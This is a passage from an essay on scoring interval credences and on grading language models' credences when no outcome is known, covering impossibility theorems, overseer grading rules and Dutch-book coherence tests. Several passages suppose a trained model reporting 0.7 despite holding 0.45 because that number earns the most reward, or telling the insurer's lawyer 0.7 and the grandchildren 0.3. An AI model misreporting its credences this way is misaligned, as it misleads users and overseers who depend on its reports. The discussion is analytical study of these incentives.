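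After 1,000 tosses their intervals are almost the same, but by then people with precise priors almost agree too. When evidence is scarce, intervals mostly change the problem of the priors from which number to start with to which set of numbers to start with. They do preserve uniqueness in special cases like the urn, where the evidence determines the endpoints.

Many defenders of uniqueness avoid intervals anyway. Smith attributes this to the difficulties with imprecise credences, one of which is how to score them. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule for imprecise credences is strictly proper, and Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a slightly generalized version of that theorem against Joyce. In the warehouse fire case, a defender of uniqueness who does adopt [0.4, 0.7] still has to explain what is wrong with [0.35, 0.75].

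## Why interval credences are hard to score

Suppose everyone agrees that [0.4, 0.7] is the right response to the warehouse file, and that a signed confession later settles who set the fire. The overseer wants to reward people for reporting the credences they really have. The Brier score does this for precise credences. An interval needs its own penalty, and a natural choice is the average of the Brier penalties for its two endpoints.

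If the owner set the fire, the penalty is 0.36 for a credence of 0.4 and 0.09 for 0.7, so the interval gets the average, 0.225. If the owner didn't, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.49, and the interval gets 0.325. But a historian who hides her doubts and reports 0.55 gets 0.2025 in the first case and 0.3025 in the second. Her penalty is 0.0225 lower either way, so she can see that the interval is a bad report whatever she thinks of the owner's guilt.

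The difference of 0.0225 is the square of half the interval's width, and the same formula holds for every interval. Reporting [0, 1] instead of 0.5 increases the penalty by 0.25.

### Why a different penalty doesn't help

If precise credences get Brier penalties, no other penalty for intervals solves the problem. Suppose an interval gets a penalty of a if the claim is true and b if it is false, where a and b are between 0 and 1. A precise report of x gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false.

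If √a + √b is less than 1, then some credence p lies between √b and 1 − √a. It follows that p² is greater than b and (1 − p)² is greater than a. Someone whose real credence is p would therefore score better by reporting the interval, whether or not the claim is true. So the rule encourages interval reports even from some people who have precise credences and ought to report them.

To avoid this, the overseer must make √a + √b at least 1. But then some number x satisfies 1 − √a ≤ x ≤ √b. For this x, (1 − x)² is at most a and x² is at most b, so reporting x does at least as well as reporting the interval in both cases. If √a + √b is greater than 1, some choices of x do strictly better in both.

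The table applies four possible rules to [0.4, 0.7].

| Penalty for the interval | If true (a) | If false (b) | √a + √b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That of the end nearer the truth | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.70 | People with precise credences between 0.4 and 0.7 do better to report the interval |
| That of the midpoint | 0.2025 | 0.3025 | 1.00 | A report of 0.55 does exactly as well |
| The average for the two ends | 0.225 | 0.325 | 1.04 | Any number from 0.53 to 0.57 does better |
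| That of the end further from the truth | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.30 | Any number between 0.4 and 0.7 does better |

The midpoint rule at least doesn't penalize the historian for reporting an interval. But it gives the same penalties to [0.4, 0.7], [0.1, 1] and 0.55, so it gives her no reason to report one rather than another.

### How general the problem is

The problem extends beyond the Brier score. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule that gives intervals real numbers as scores is strictly proper. A rule is continuous if small changes in the interval make only small changes in the score.

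A continuous scoring rule can't give everyone with an interval credence a reason to prefer reporting their own interval. Take two intervals that get different penalties if the claim is true. You can change one gradually into the other by at least two routes, for example through narrower intervals or through wider ones. Along each route, the penalty takes every value between the two original penalties. So two different intervals, one on each route, must get the same penalty if the claim is true. If the claim is false, one of these two intervals gets a penalty no higher than the other's, so someone who honestly reports the other one has no reason to prefer it. The argument doesn't apply to precise credences, because there is only one way to move gradually from 0.4 to 0.7.

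Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler considered giving up continuity, since a sudden jump in the penalty might make sense when an interval shrinks to a single number. But they found that the penalty would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere, and there seems to be no good reason for that. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, asks which credences to have, not just which to report. Schoenfield assumes that scores for intervals run from 0 to 1 and extend some reasonable continuous score for precise credences, and that no coherent attitude has a rival that is at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. It follows that for every interval credence in a yes-or-no question, some precise credence is exactly as accurate whatever the answer. Schoenfield concludes that if all requirements of rationality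 come from the pursuit of accuracy, rationality can't require intervals.

When a question has more than two possible answers, a tie on one answer no longer guarantees a tie on the others. In *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, Berger and Das extend the result to these questions by assuming that the accuracy of a whole set of credences depends only on the accuracy of each one. They also show that some intervals do worse than tie.

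Their example uses two dice of unknown bias, one with four sides and one with five. Suppose you have a credence of [0, 1] in each face. If that interval always scores the same as some precise credence x, your credences about each die score the same as a credence of x in every face. Those credences are coherent for the four-sided die only if x is 1/4, and for the five-sided die only if x is 1/5. So for at least one die, your intervals score the same as incoherent credences, and some coherent precise credences would score better however that die lands. Under the midpoint rule, for example, x is 0.5 and the penalties for the four-sided die always add up to 1, while credences of 1/4 in each face would always get a total penalty of 0.75.

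### Scores that aren't single numbers

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) describes how the Delphi group, which ran the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the United States, scored interval forecasts of quantities such as case numbers. The group's rule adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing the true value, which grows with the size of the miss. That makes sense for case numbers, because the true number can fall inside the interval. But the outcome of a yes-or-no question is 0 or 1, so it always falls outside an interval such as [0.4, 0.7]. For a precise credence, the width is zero and the score is a multiple of the distance between the credence and the outcome, which rewards people for claiming certainty.

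Joyce's answer to the impossibility theorem is that an imprecise credence needs an imprecise score. If the owner is guilty, the interval [0.4, 0.7] might receive a range of penalties from 0.09 to 0.36, and [0.5, 0.6] a range from 0.16 to 0.25. But it is unclear which range is better, so an overseer couldn't use them to decide which report deserves the higher reward.

Schoenfield argues that scores of this kind wouldn't justify requiring intervals anyway. An interval centred on 0.5 for a coin toss treats heads and tails alike, so its score should be the same however the coin lands. The same goes for a precise 0.5. If either attitude scored better on heads, it would also score better on tails and would dominate the other. Since neither should dominate, neither is ever more accurate. This is a problem for precise credences too, because accuracy then gives you no reason to prefer 0.5 to the interval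 even when you know the coin is fair.

*Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011) generalises the Brier score by treating the lower and upper ends of an interval as separate, one-sided forecasts. In their 2012 version, as Berger and Das present it, a lower end x gets a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 + x² if it is false. An upper end y gets 1 + (1 − y)² if the claim is true and y² if it is false. To compare two reports, you look at their lower ends first and use the upper ends only to break a tie.

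The extra 1 makes honesty the best policy for a cautious forecaster, who judges each report by its worst expected penalty across her interval. If the chance of the claim is p, the expected penalty for a lower end x is

1 − 2px + x²

This is highest when p is lowest, so for someone with a credence of [0.4, 0.7], the worst case for the lower end is p = 0.4, and the best report for that case is x = 0.4. The worst case for the upper end is p = 0.7, and the best report is y = 0.7.

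The method is ingenious, but it works only if the two penalties stay separate. For [0.4, 0.7], the penalties add up to 1.45 if the claim is true and 1.65 if it is false. Reporting 0.55 for both ends gives totals of 1.405 and 1.605, which are lower in both cases. Adding the penalties just gives the average score for the two ends again, doubled and with 1 added.

### Counting bad bets and missed ones

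Konek keeps numerical scores but builds them from two kinds of error, accepting a bet that loses and failing to accept one that wins. In a simplified version for a single claim, the historian can buy or sell tickets at every price from $0 to $1, and each ticket pays $1 if the owner set the fire. With a credence of [0.4, 0.7], she buys below 40 cents and sells above 70 cents.

If the owner did it, she loses money on every ticket she sold, for a total of 0.3²/2 = 0.045 across all prices. She also misses the profit she could have made by buying at prices above 40 cents, which is 0.6²/2 = 0.18. Together these make 0.225, the same as the average of the Brier penalties. If the owner is innocent, she loses 0.08 and misses 0.245 in profit, for a total of 0.325. So if both kinds of error count equally, she should still report 0.55.

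Now suppose that losses count three times as much as missed profits, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. The interval's penalties fall to 0.1575 and 0.2425. The penalties for 0.55 don't change, because a precise credence has equal amounts of both errors. The interval now scores better, as she hoped.

Intervals also score better than precise credences in cases where they shouldn't. These weights are equivalent to an earlier rule of Konek's, which averages the penalties for the most and least accurate credences in the interval and gives more weight to the most accurate. Berger and Das work out the case where that weight is 3/4. A report of [0.2, 0.8] on a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.19 however the coin lands, while a report of 0.5 gets 0.25, so even someone who knows that the coin is fair would do better to report the interval.

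Konek's newer work aims for less than strict propriety. For each coherent attitude, Konek wants to construct at least one rule under which nothing dominates that attitude, while every incoherent attitude is dominated. The paper's construction for three possible outcomes achieves the first part, but the second depends on two conjectures. Even if both are true, the overseer still wouldn't have one rule that encourages everybody to report their real interval.

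Konek accepts that forecasters may still misreport and thinks this can be useful. If experts are too afraid of error, a rule that makes them report narrower intervals may extract helpful information. Public health officials might instead want a rule that makes experts report wider ones. Either rule is reasonable if you know which way your forecasters tend to err, but using it means giving up on learning their actual credences. Horowitz and colleagues also note that Konek's framework rests on the permissive idea that there are many good ways to balance avoiding error against pinning down the truth, which makes it an awkward choice for someone defending [0.4, 0.7] as the only rational credence.

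### Announcing how the interval will be used

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), a machine-learning paper, proves that if the decision-maker tells the forecaster nothing, no score for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper, and any that is proper gives every report the same score. It proposes that the decision-maker announce how they will turn the interval into a decision, for example by averaging it or by preparing for the worst case. The forecaster can then use the same method to settle her own indecision. To elicit the whole interval, the decision-maker chooses the method at random.

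Suppose the decision-maker will toss a fair coin to choose the lower or upper end of the reported interval, then apply the Brier score to that end. The forecaster will report 0.4 and 0.7 if she is willing to judge the lower end by her lowest credence and the upper end by her highest. But her penalty, averaged over the toss, will then be 0.225 if the claim is true and 0.325 if it is false, and she could lower both figures by reporting 0.55 for each end.

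The paper also describes a method by Singh and colleagues (2024) for cases where the two sides can't communicate. It trains a portfolio of predictors in advance and gives them all to the decision-maker. This avoids having to elicit an honest interval from any one predictor, but the decision-maker then has to choose which of them to rely on.

### What a model would learn from these scores

Training changes a model in whatever way improves its score. The model doesn't choose a decision rule and reason from it, as the cautious forecaster does. Konek points out that the standard software needs a score that is a single real number and changes smoothly. The impossibility results apply to scores of this kind.

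If developers trained a model with the average of the two Brier penalties, it would learn to shrink its intervals to their midpoints. The incentive depends on the width of the interval, not on the evidence. A model that reported 0.55 instead of [0.4, 0.7] would lower its penalty by 0.0225, whether it had misread a clear file or correctly read an unclear one.

The midpoint rule would remove this pressure on yes-or-no questions without replacing it, so users' preferences could determine what the model reports, as they could on questions that are never scored. Developers could instead encourage intervals by reducing the penalty for them, but the model would then learn to report intervals for fair coins too.

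According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Richard Pettigrew and Hannes Leitgeb see the impossibility theorem as another reason to reject imprecise credences. But Carr's *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some accuracy measures do recommend imprecision when paired with the right decision rules. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield object that the standard measures let people switch back and forth between intervals and numbers without new evidence. Their alternative builds on Horowitz's idea of judging credences by the guesses they support. It still lets you move arbitrarily from an interval to a number, but not back.

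Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude instead that accuracy isn't all that matters. Suppose Alison, a historian, knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while Bill believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs about Arthur are equally accurate, but Alison has much better evidence. An interval may likewise show how good someone's evidence is, even if it makes their credence no more accurate. For example, a defender of intervals might recommend 0.5 to someone who has tossed a mysterious coin dozens of times and judged it fair, but [0, 1] to someone who has never seen it tossed. A model trained on the average of the two Brier penalties would learn to report 0.5 in both situations, so its user couldn't tell them apart.

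## What an overseer rewards by grading against a number, a range or a stated prior

Every penalty for an interval depends on an outcome, and no outcome will ever be known for the warehouse fire. To train a model on questions like this, an overseer has to grade against something else, such as their own number, a range of acceptable numbers, a likelihood ratio or a list of reasons, and the choice affects what the model learns.

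Philosophers who write about permissivism and engineers who train models with judges rarely discuss using permitted ranges in training, so comparing the rules means extrapolating from both literatures. The warehouse calculations are illustrations, not experimental results.

| What the overseer grades against | What the model learns | Where the rule breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One number | To predict the overseer's credence, including the prior behind it | The overseer's prior is wrong, or is only one of several rational ones |
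| A range of numbers | To stay inside the range | Anything else that affects the reward picks the number |
| A likelihood ratio, with the prior stated separately | To report how strongly the evidence favours the claim | Readers disagree about the likelihoods too |
| A list of reasons | To mention the evidence and handle it correctly | The list doesn't fix how much each reason weighs |

### Matching the overseer's number

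The simplest rule is the Brier score with the overseer's own credence, s, in place of the outcome, so a report of q gets the penalty (q − s)². It suits a defender of uniqueness who follows Dogramaci and Horowitz in treating the credence the defender would have on the evidence as the rational one. The overseer's credence in the warehouse claim is 0.4, so a model that reports 0.6 gets a penalty of 0.04 and learns to report a lower credence.

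The model learns little from one correction, but over many it learns the overseer's prior. Suppose the model starts every arson case with a credence of 0.2, the overseer starts with 0.1, and they always agree on how strong the evidence is.

| Likelihood ratio of the file | Model's credence | Overseer's credence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

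The model is penalised each time even though it reads every file correctly. The simplest way for it to avoid all the penalties is to adopt a prior of 0.1, which the overseer never has to state. If owners really set one in five of these fires, the training has made the model worse. In that case, 60 per cent of the owners whose files have a likelihood ratio of 6 will be guilty, and reporting 0.4 for them adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty.

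When a model can't predict which of several overseers will grade a report, its average penalty is lowest if it reports the mean of their credences. If those credences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the model learns to report 0.4, a credence none of the overseers holds.

Other forecasters can supply the standard for grading in place of an overseer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divided forecasters into two teams and rewarded each person for predicting the other team's median. On questions with checkable answers, these forecasters were as accurate as others rewarded by a proper scoring rule, and more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. Forecasters with excellent records then used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, although nobody can check such estimates directly.

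That is good evidence that matching can work among careful people who reason alike. But Karger and colleagues concede that a forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic has a reason to misreport their own belief. Their argument that the method rewards hard work also assumes that hard-working forecasters expect each other to reach the same answer.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) explicitly make a similar assumption, that all the forecasters share a prior and know that they do. In their market, forecasters report one after another and see all the earlier reports. After each report, the market has a fixed probability of closing. When it closes, it pays most forecasters according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final report, and gives the last few a flat fee. The final report can stand in for the truth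 because the last forecaster has the most information. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under the shared-prior assumption and some others.

Uniqueness would justify assuming a common prior among perfectly rational Bayesians, because only one prior would be permissible. If permissivism is true, they may have different priors, and an honest report may not get the best score. For example, a model with a credence of 0.6 might expect the final forecaster to start from a lower prior and end at 0.4 whatever the model reports. The model would then expect to score best by reporting 0.4.

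*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the same family of methods to language models. It relies on the principle that truthful and informative answers are more useful for predicting other answers. Models trained on much the same text may come closer to sharing a prior than people do. That would make honest reporting more stable, though the shared prior could still be a bad one.

### Accepting any number in a range

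An overseer who leans towards permissivism might give full marks to any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, so models with different priors aren't penalized as long as they stay in that range. But because the reward is the same throughout the range, even slight pressure from elsewhere can determine which credence a model reports.

Suppose users slightly prefer higher numbers, which adds a bonus of 0.01 times the reported credence. A report of 0.7 earns a bonus of 0.007 and a report of 0.3 earns 0.003. Since the two reports otherwise score the same, the model learns to report 0.7. If the overseer had instead penalized the squared distance from 0.5, the best report would have been 0.505, so the same bonus would have moved the report by 0.005 instead of 0.2.

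This matters most when someone has to act. If the historian will name the owner as an arsonist in her book whenever the credence is above 0.5, she will do so because the model reported 0.7, even though the range extends to both sides of 0.5 and so allows either choice. White's juror also had a permitted range that included the threshold, but had at least reached a credence by weighing the evidence. The model might have had a credence of 0.45 and reported 0.7 only because that number got the highest reward.

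If an overseer grades each report separately, a model could tell the insurer's lawyer 0.7 and the owner's grandchildren 0.3, and get full marks both times. Interpersonal permissivists wouldn't accept this, because a single reasoner is changing its credence to suit the audience. The rule can reward irrational behaviour even if every number from 0.3 to 0.7 is a rational credence for somebody.

The overseer could break ties in favour of the middle of the range, but that is a weaker form of matching a number. Asking the model for the whole range brings back the difficulty of scoring intervals. A more modest remedy is for the overseer to check whether the range includes the threshold for the decision. If the range is 0.55 to 0.7, the historian will name the owner whichever number she gets, although she would still lose some accuracy if that number were far from her own. If the range is 0.3 to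 0.7, the overseer can tell her that the file doesn't settle the decision and that it is hers to make.

### Asking for the prior and the likelihood ratio

The model and the overseer disagree about the owner's guilt but agree that the file is six times as likely if the owner is guilty as if the owner is innocent. The overseer could therefore ask the model to report its prior and its likelihood ratio separately, and grade only the ratio and the arithmetic. If the model reported a prior of 0.2, a ratio of 6 and a credence of 0.6, the overseer could give it full marks without accepting the prior.

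The historian benefits even more, because she can substitute her own prior. A prior of 0.1 gives her a credence of 0.4, and a prior of 0.5 gives her 0.86. She can also see whether the model started from assumptions she would reject. If a bonus for high numbers leads the model to inflate its prior, she can replace that prior with her own.

Separating the two also makes part of the prior easier to check. The model's figure of one in five is already based on background knowledge about warehouse fires, so old insurance records might show that it is too high.

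This works best when each hypothesis fixes the probability of the evidence, as when the question is which of two known coins somebody tossed. "The owner didn't do it" is too broad to do that. In the earlier example of the increased insurance, two readers got different likelihood ratios because they disagreed about how many innocent owners had growing businesses. The table shows how much this disagreement matters at different priors.

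| Share of innocent owners with growing businesses | Likelihood ratio | Credence from a prior of 0.1 | From 0.2 | From 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Moving down a column changes the credence about as much as a moderate change of prior does. An overseer who thinks the share is 20% and marks a ratio of 2.4 wrong is again teaching the model a prior, this time about businesses.

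The model could state the share too and let the historian change it. But "an innocent owner of a growing business" is a broad description, since some such owners had new stock to protect and others had a persuasive broker. Readers may also disagree about how pieces of evidence depend on each other. If two witnesses against the owner each have a likelihood ratio of 2, their combined ratio is 4 if they are independent but only 2 if the second is repeating the first. A prior of 0.1 would rise to 0.31 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. At some point the overseer has to stop asking for further assumptions and decide whether the remaining ones are reasonable.

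### Grading the reasons

An overseer could ignore the number and grade the reasoning. In the warehouse case, the overseer might check whether the model mentioned the insurance policy and the faulty wiring, got the dates right, noted that the witnesses conflict and avoided counting the same fact twice. These checks would catch many mistakes. But one model might give more weight to the insurance and report 0.6, while another gives more weight to the wiring and reports 0.4, and both could pass every check.

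Something similar happens when language models judge each other's answers. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and factual accuracy. They set aside two judges whose attribute judgments depended heavily on which response came first. When two of the remaining judges preferred different responses overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

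In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which home-workout plan was better. All of them thought one plan was more specific, and all 18 who gave consistent answers about insight thought the other was more insightful. They disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. Cao and colleagues estimated the weight each judge gave to each attribute, and found that the weights differed between judges but were stable for each judge. In a small test on 21 disputed cases, seven people also agreed far more often about attributes (92.8%) than about which response was better (57.6%).

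The analogy with the warehouse is loose because these judges were comparing responses, not forming credences. Agreement was also lower than the high average for some important attributes. For example, judges who preferred different responses agreed only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate.

Cao and colleagues point out that a rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters. They learned new weights from a set of reference labels, which raised agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. For the warehouse question, the only labels available to an overseer are somebody's opinions about the right credence. If the overseer instead writes exact weights into the checklist, the checklist determines a number, and the model is again graded on whether it matches the overseer.

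### What disagreement on a panel means

Suppose an overseer who doesn't trust their own number asks five readers for theirs, and the answers run from 0.3 to 0.7. The spread could come from error, noise or rational differences in how people weigh evidence. Somebody may have missed the inspector's report, for example, or some readers might give different numbers if they read the file again tomorrow. The overseer can't tell from the answers alone how much each source contributes, so 0.3 to 0.7 may not be the permitted range.

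In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), model judges looked for distortions in retellings of real events, and three of the authors then labeled 50 cases on which the judges had split. The three people were unanimous in four out of ten cases where the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion occurred, but in only one out of ten where the judges had disagreed about whether a change was legitimate. In these latter cases, the people's agreement was slightly below chance. One author accepted almost all of the changes as the narrator's prerogative, while another objected to most of them. This suggests that the cases were hard to settle, but it doesn't show whether more than one answer was right. The authors published the judgments separately instead of combining them.

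Even a unanimous panel can be hard to interpret. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), three model judges all disagreed with a human voter on 15.8% of 2,351 comparisons. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, or some of the voters may have had unusual preferences, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

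Asking each reader several times helps measure noise. If one reader answers 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 and another answers 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, the variance of the six numbers is about 0.0117. The difference between the two readers' averages accounts for 0.01 of that, so most of the spread isn't noise.

Model judges often give nearly the same answers when a question is repeated. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that when a judge answered the same question three times, individual verdicts departed from the majority only 1.27% of the time on average. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine leading models on deliberately difficult cases and found that repeating a question, adding a meaningless string or reordering the arguments changed between 2% and 9% of verdicts. A persistent gap of 0.2 between two models is therefore unlikely to be just noise, but it could still arise because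 one model misreads the insurance policy every time.

Exchanging reasons can reveal mistakes that repetition can't. If one reader overlooked the faulty wiring, another can point it out. If they still disagree after considering all the same facts, they probably weigh those facts differently.

| Source of the gap | When each reader answers again | When readers exchange reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Numbers scatter, and the averages come together | No lasting gap to explain |
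| A mistake the reader can recognise | The gap usually remains | The gap shrinks |
| A mistake the reader can't recognise | The gap remains | The gap usually remains |
| A permitted difference | The gap remains | The gap may remain |

The last two rows look almost the same, so these tests can't establish that a difference is permitted. Agreement after a discussion also doesn't prove that somebody had made a mistake. In *Jagged Judges*, scripted challenges changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Some challenges offered counterarguments, while others appealed to an expert or to an invented consensus. A second model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed 62% to 91%. Where the right answer was known, most changes were away from it, including 70% of those caused by the second model.

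An overseer could reduce this problem by passing on reasons without saying who gave them or how many readers agree. Including a few irrelevant reasons would also help, by showing whether the readers move just as far for those. Another reason to withhold the readers' numbers is that learning that an equally reliable person disagrees is itself new evidence, as Titelbaum and Kopec's Reasoning Room showed. If two readers see each other's numbers and both move to 0.5, their original credences of 0.4 and 0.6 may still have been rational.

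Disagreement among models, even when unexplained, is a useful warning that a verdict may change. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the initial majority among the nine models was a better predictor of which verdicts would later change than any one model's consistency.

### Judges that report how sure they are

Some model judges now report how likely an answer is to be right, instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor 2026), a judge reads a solution to a maths problem, and its probability that the final answer is correct becomes the reward. A small model trained this way improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on 500 problems, compared with 76.9% for a model trained with the answer key and 72.8% for one trained with random rewards.

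The judge never saw the answer key during this training, but Agnihotri and Kapoor had first calibrated it on 1,024 answers labelled right or wrong. The calibration didn't carry over well to harder problems, where the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 but only 17% were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating it on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, which is easy in mathematics but impossible for warehouse fires that nobody can explain.

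Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration in a new subject using labelled answers only from another subject, unless it assumes something about how the judge's scores relate to the truth in the new one. For example, the judge could see exactly the same files and give the same scores in two possible worlds, with a quarter of the claims true at every score in one world and three quarters in the other. A procedure that can't distinguish the worlds must give the same probabilities in both. If it always gives 0.5, it is wrong by 0.25 in each world, and any other choice does worse in at least one of them.

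A judge could decline to grade when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes one that searches the web and, if it is still unsure, passes the case to a person. But its designers set the threshold for "unsure" using cases that people had already labelled, and on the warehouse question the person could offer only another opinion.

In mathematics, the judge's probability is the probability that an answer is correct. Its meaning is less clear when the answer is itself a credence, such as "0.6 that the owner did it". The judge might report its own credence that the owner did it, but grading the model against that would reward it for matching another overseer's number. Or the judge might report the probability that 0.6 is the credence the file supports. To calibrate that probability, developers would need a collection of files with known correct credences, which nobody has.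 Reporting it would also assume that the file supports only one credence.

### Ignorance of the right number, or several right numbers

Suppose the overseer has ruled out every credence below 0.3 and above 0.7 and can't narrow the range further. Perhaps only one credence in that range is rational and the overseer doesn't know which, or perhaps all of them are.

Horowitz and colleagues disagree about whether an adviser gets better results by saying "I don't know which credence is rational" than by saying "they all are". The two verdicts may be even harder to tell apart for a model in training, because the overseer has to turn either one into a reward. An overseer who doesn't know whether 0.4 or 0.6 is right may have no reason to reward one more than the other, and an overseer who thinks both are rational has no reason to either.

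The cases aren't quite the same if the ignorant overseer has a view about where the right number probably lies. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected squared distance from the right number is about 0.013 for a report of 0.5 and about 0.053 for a report of 0.7. She then has a reason to prefer 0.5 that an overseer who thinks all the numbers are rational doesn't have. But her preference depends on her own credences about what is rational, and the model may reasonably have different ones.

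The more important difference is in what could be discovered later. Schoenfield gives the example of someone who wants to know how likely it is that another poker player has a straight, and who treats every hand as equally likely but hasn't done the calculation. An overseer in the same position might accept any credence from 0.001 to 0.01. But 10,200 of the 2,598,960 possible five-card hands are ordinary straights, so once the overseer does the calculation, only about 0.0039 is acceptable, and a report of 0.01 that got full marks turns out to have been a mistake.

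If uniqueness is true, better epistemology could in principle do the same for the warehouse. Horowitz and Dogramaci think progress of this kind is slow but real. Their examples include the discovery that credences should obey the laws of probability and match known chances. If several credences are permitted, better epistemology might still show that 0.3 was never rational, but it would eventually reach a range that it couldn't narrow further.

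Schoenfield points out that permissivists can hope to narrow their opinions by reflection too. If a permissivist and a defender of uniqueness both have a credence of [0.4, 0.7] about rain in Honolulu a hundred years from now, they have the same reasons to think harder about it. She doubts that any amount of thought would lead either to a single number, except arbitrarily. So an overseer who narrows the range a little hasn't learned which kind of range it is.

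An overseer can still prepare for both possibilities by keeping the file and the model's stated prior and likelihoods with each grade. If someone later finds a principle that rules out a prior of 0.2, the overseer can identify the reports that depended on that prior and correct the training. The overseer couldn't do this with a record that showed only a credence of 0.7 and full marks.

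## Tests of a model's credences that need no agreed prior

An overseer who can't tell whether the warehouse file supports 0.4 or 0.6 can still identify some mistakes. Suppose the model gives a credence of 0.6 that the owner set the fire, 0.2 that somebody else set it and 0.3 that it was an accident. Exactly one of these is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. No coherent prior could produce these three credences, so the model has made a mistake whatever the file supports.

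The traditional way to measure such a mistake is to treat credences as prices. Suppose the model will pay or accept 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the owner started the fire, and 20 and 30 cents for similar tickets on the other two claims. A bettor can sell the model one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, making 10 cents whatever caused the fire. A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book.

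In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences in a finite number of claims are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them, meaning no package of bets, at prices set by the credences, that makes money in every possible case. It is easy to show that coherent credences rule out a Dutch book. If all the credences come from one probability function, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that function. Any package of the bets then also has an expected profit of zero, so it can't make money in every possible case.

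For the other direction, we can write each possible case as a list of ones and zeros that shows which claims are true in it. The coherent sets of credences are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. If a set of credences is not one of these averages, a flat surface separates it from them, and the slope of the surface in each direction gives the bettor's stake on each claim.

### Finding the largest guaranteed profit

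A linear program can find the best Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this one. Let pᵢ be the credence in claim i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in case j and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on claim i, which is negative if the bettor sells. The program chooses the stakes to maximise

the smallest value, over all cases j, of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

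while keeping the total size of the stakes, Σ|bᵢ|, at 1 or less. The answer is the profit that the bettor can guarantee per unit staked. It is zero exactly when the credences are coherent. It also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting: it is the smallest distance d such that you could make the credences coherent by moving each of them by at most d.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a model gave a credence of 0.4000 that a stock's return the next day would fall in a range just below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in one range or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a ticket on each range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return falls in either range, the bettor receives a third and pays out a third. If it falls in neither, no money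 changes hands. In every case the bettor keeps the 0.0111 difference between the two prices. Raising the two lower credences by 0.0111 each and reducing the third by the same amount would make them coherent.

Nobody trades with these models, so the profit is only a measure of their incoherence. But incoherence also reduces accuracy, as it did for Ben, whose credences in rain and no rain added up to more than 1. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy 2026) extends the general result that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones lowers the total Brier penalty whatever the truth is. An overseer can therefore recommend the correction without knowing the answer.

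### How coherent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, for a total of 365,100 elicitations. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days, without the stock's name, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session, so a model couldn't see its other answers.

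The mean guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence was easier to measure than accuracy, since the profits clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models and the Brier scores only 32.

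Andrews and Sarkar studied GPT-OSS-120B in more detail because it had seemed especially coherent. It did worse on questions with richer logical connections, such as those linking two stocks or two days. Randomness wasn't the main problem, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five passes. Nearly all the incoherence disappeared when the model saw all 14 questions at once and answered them in one session.

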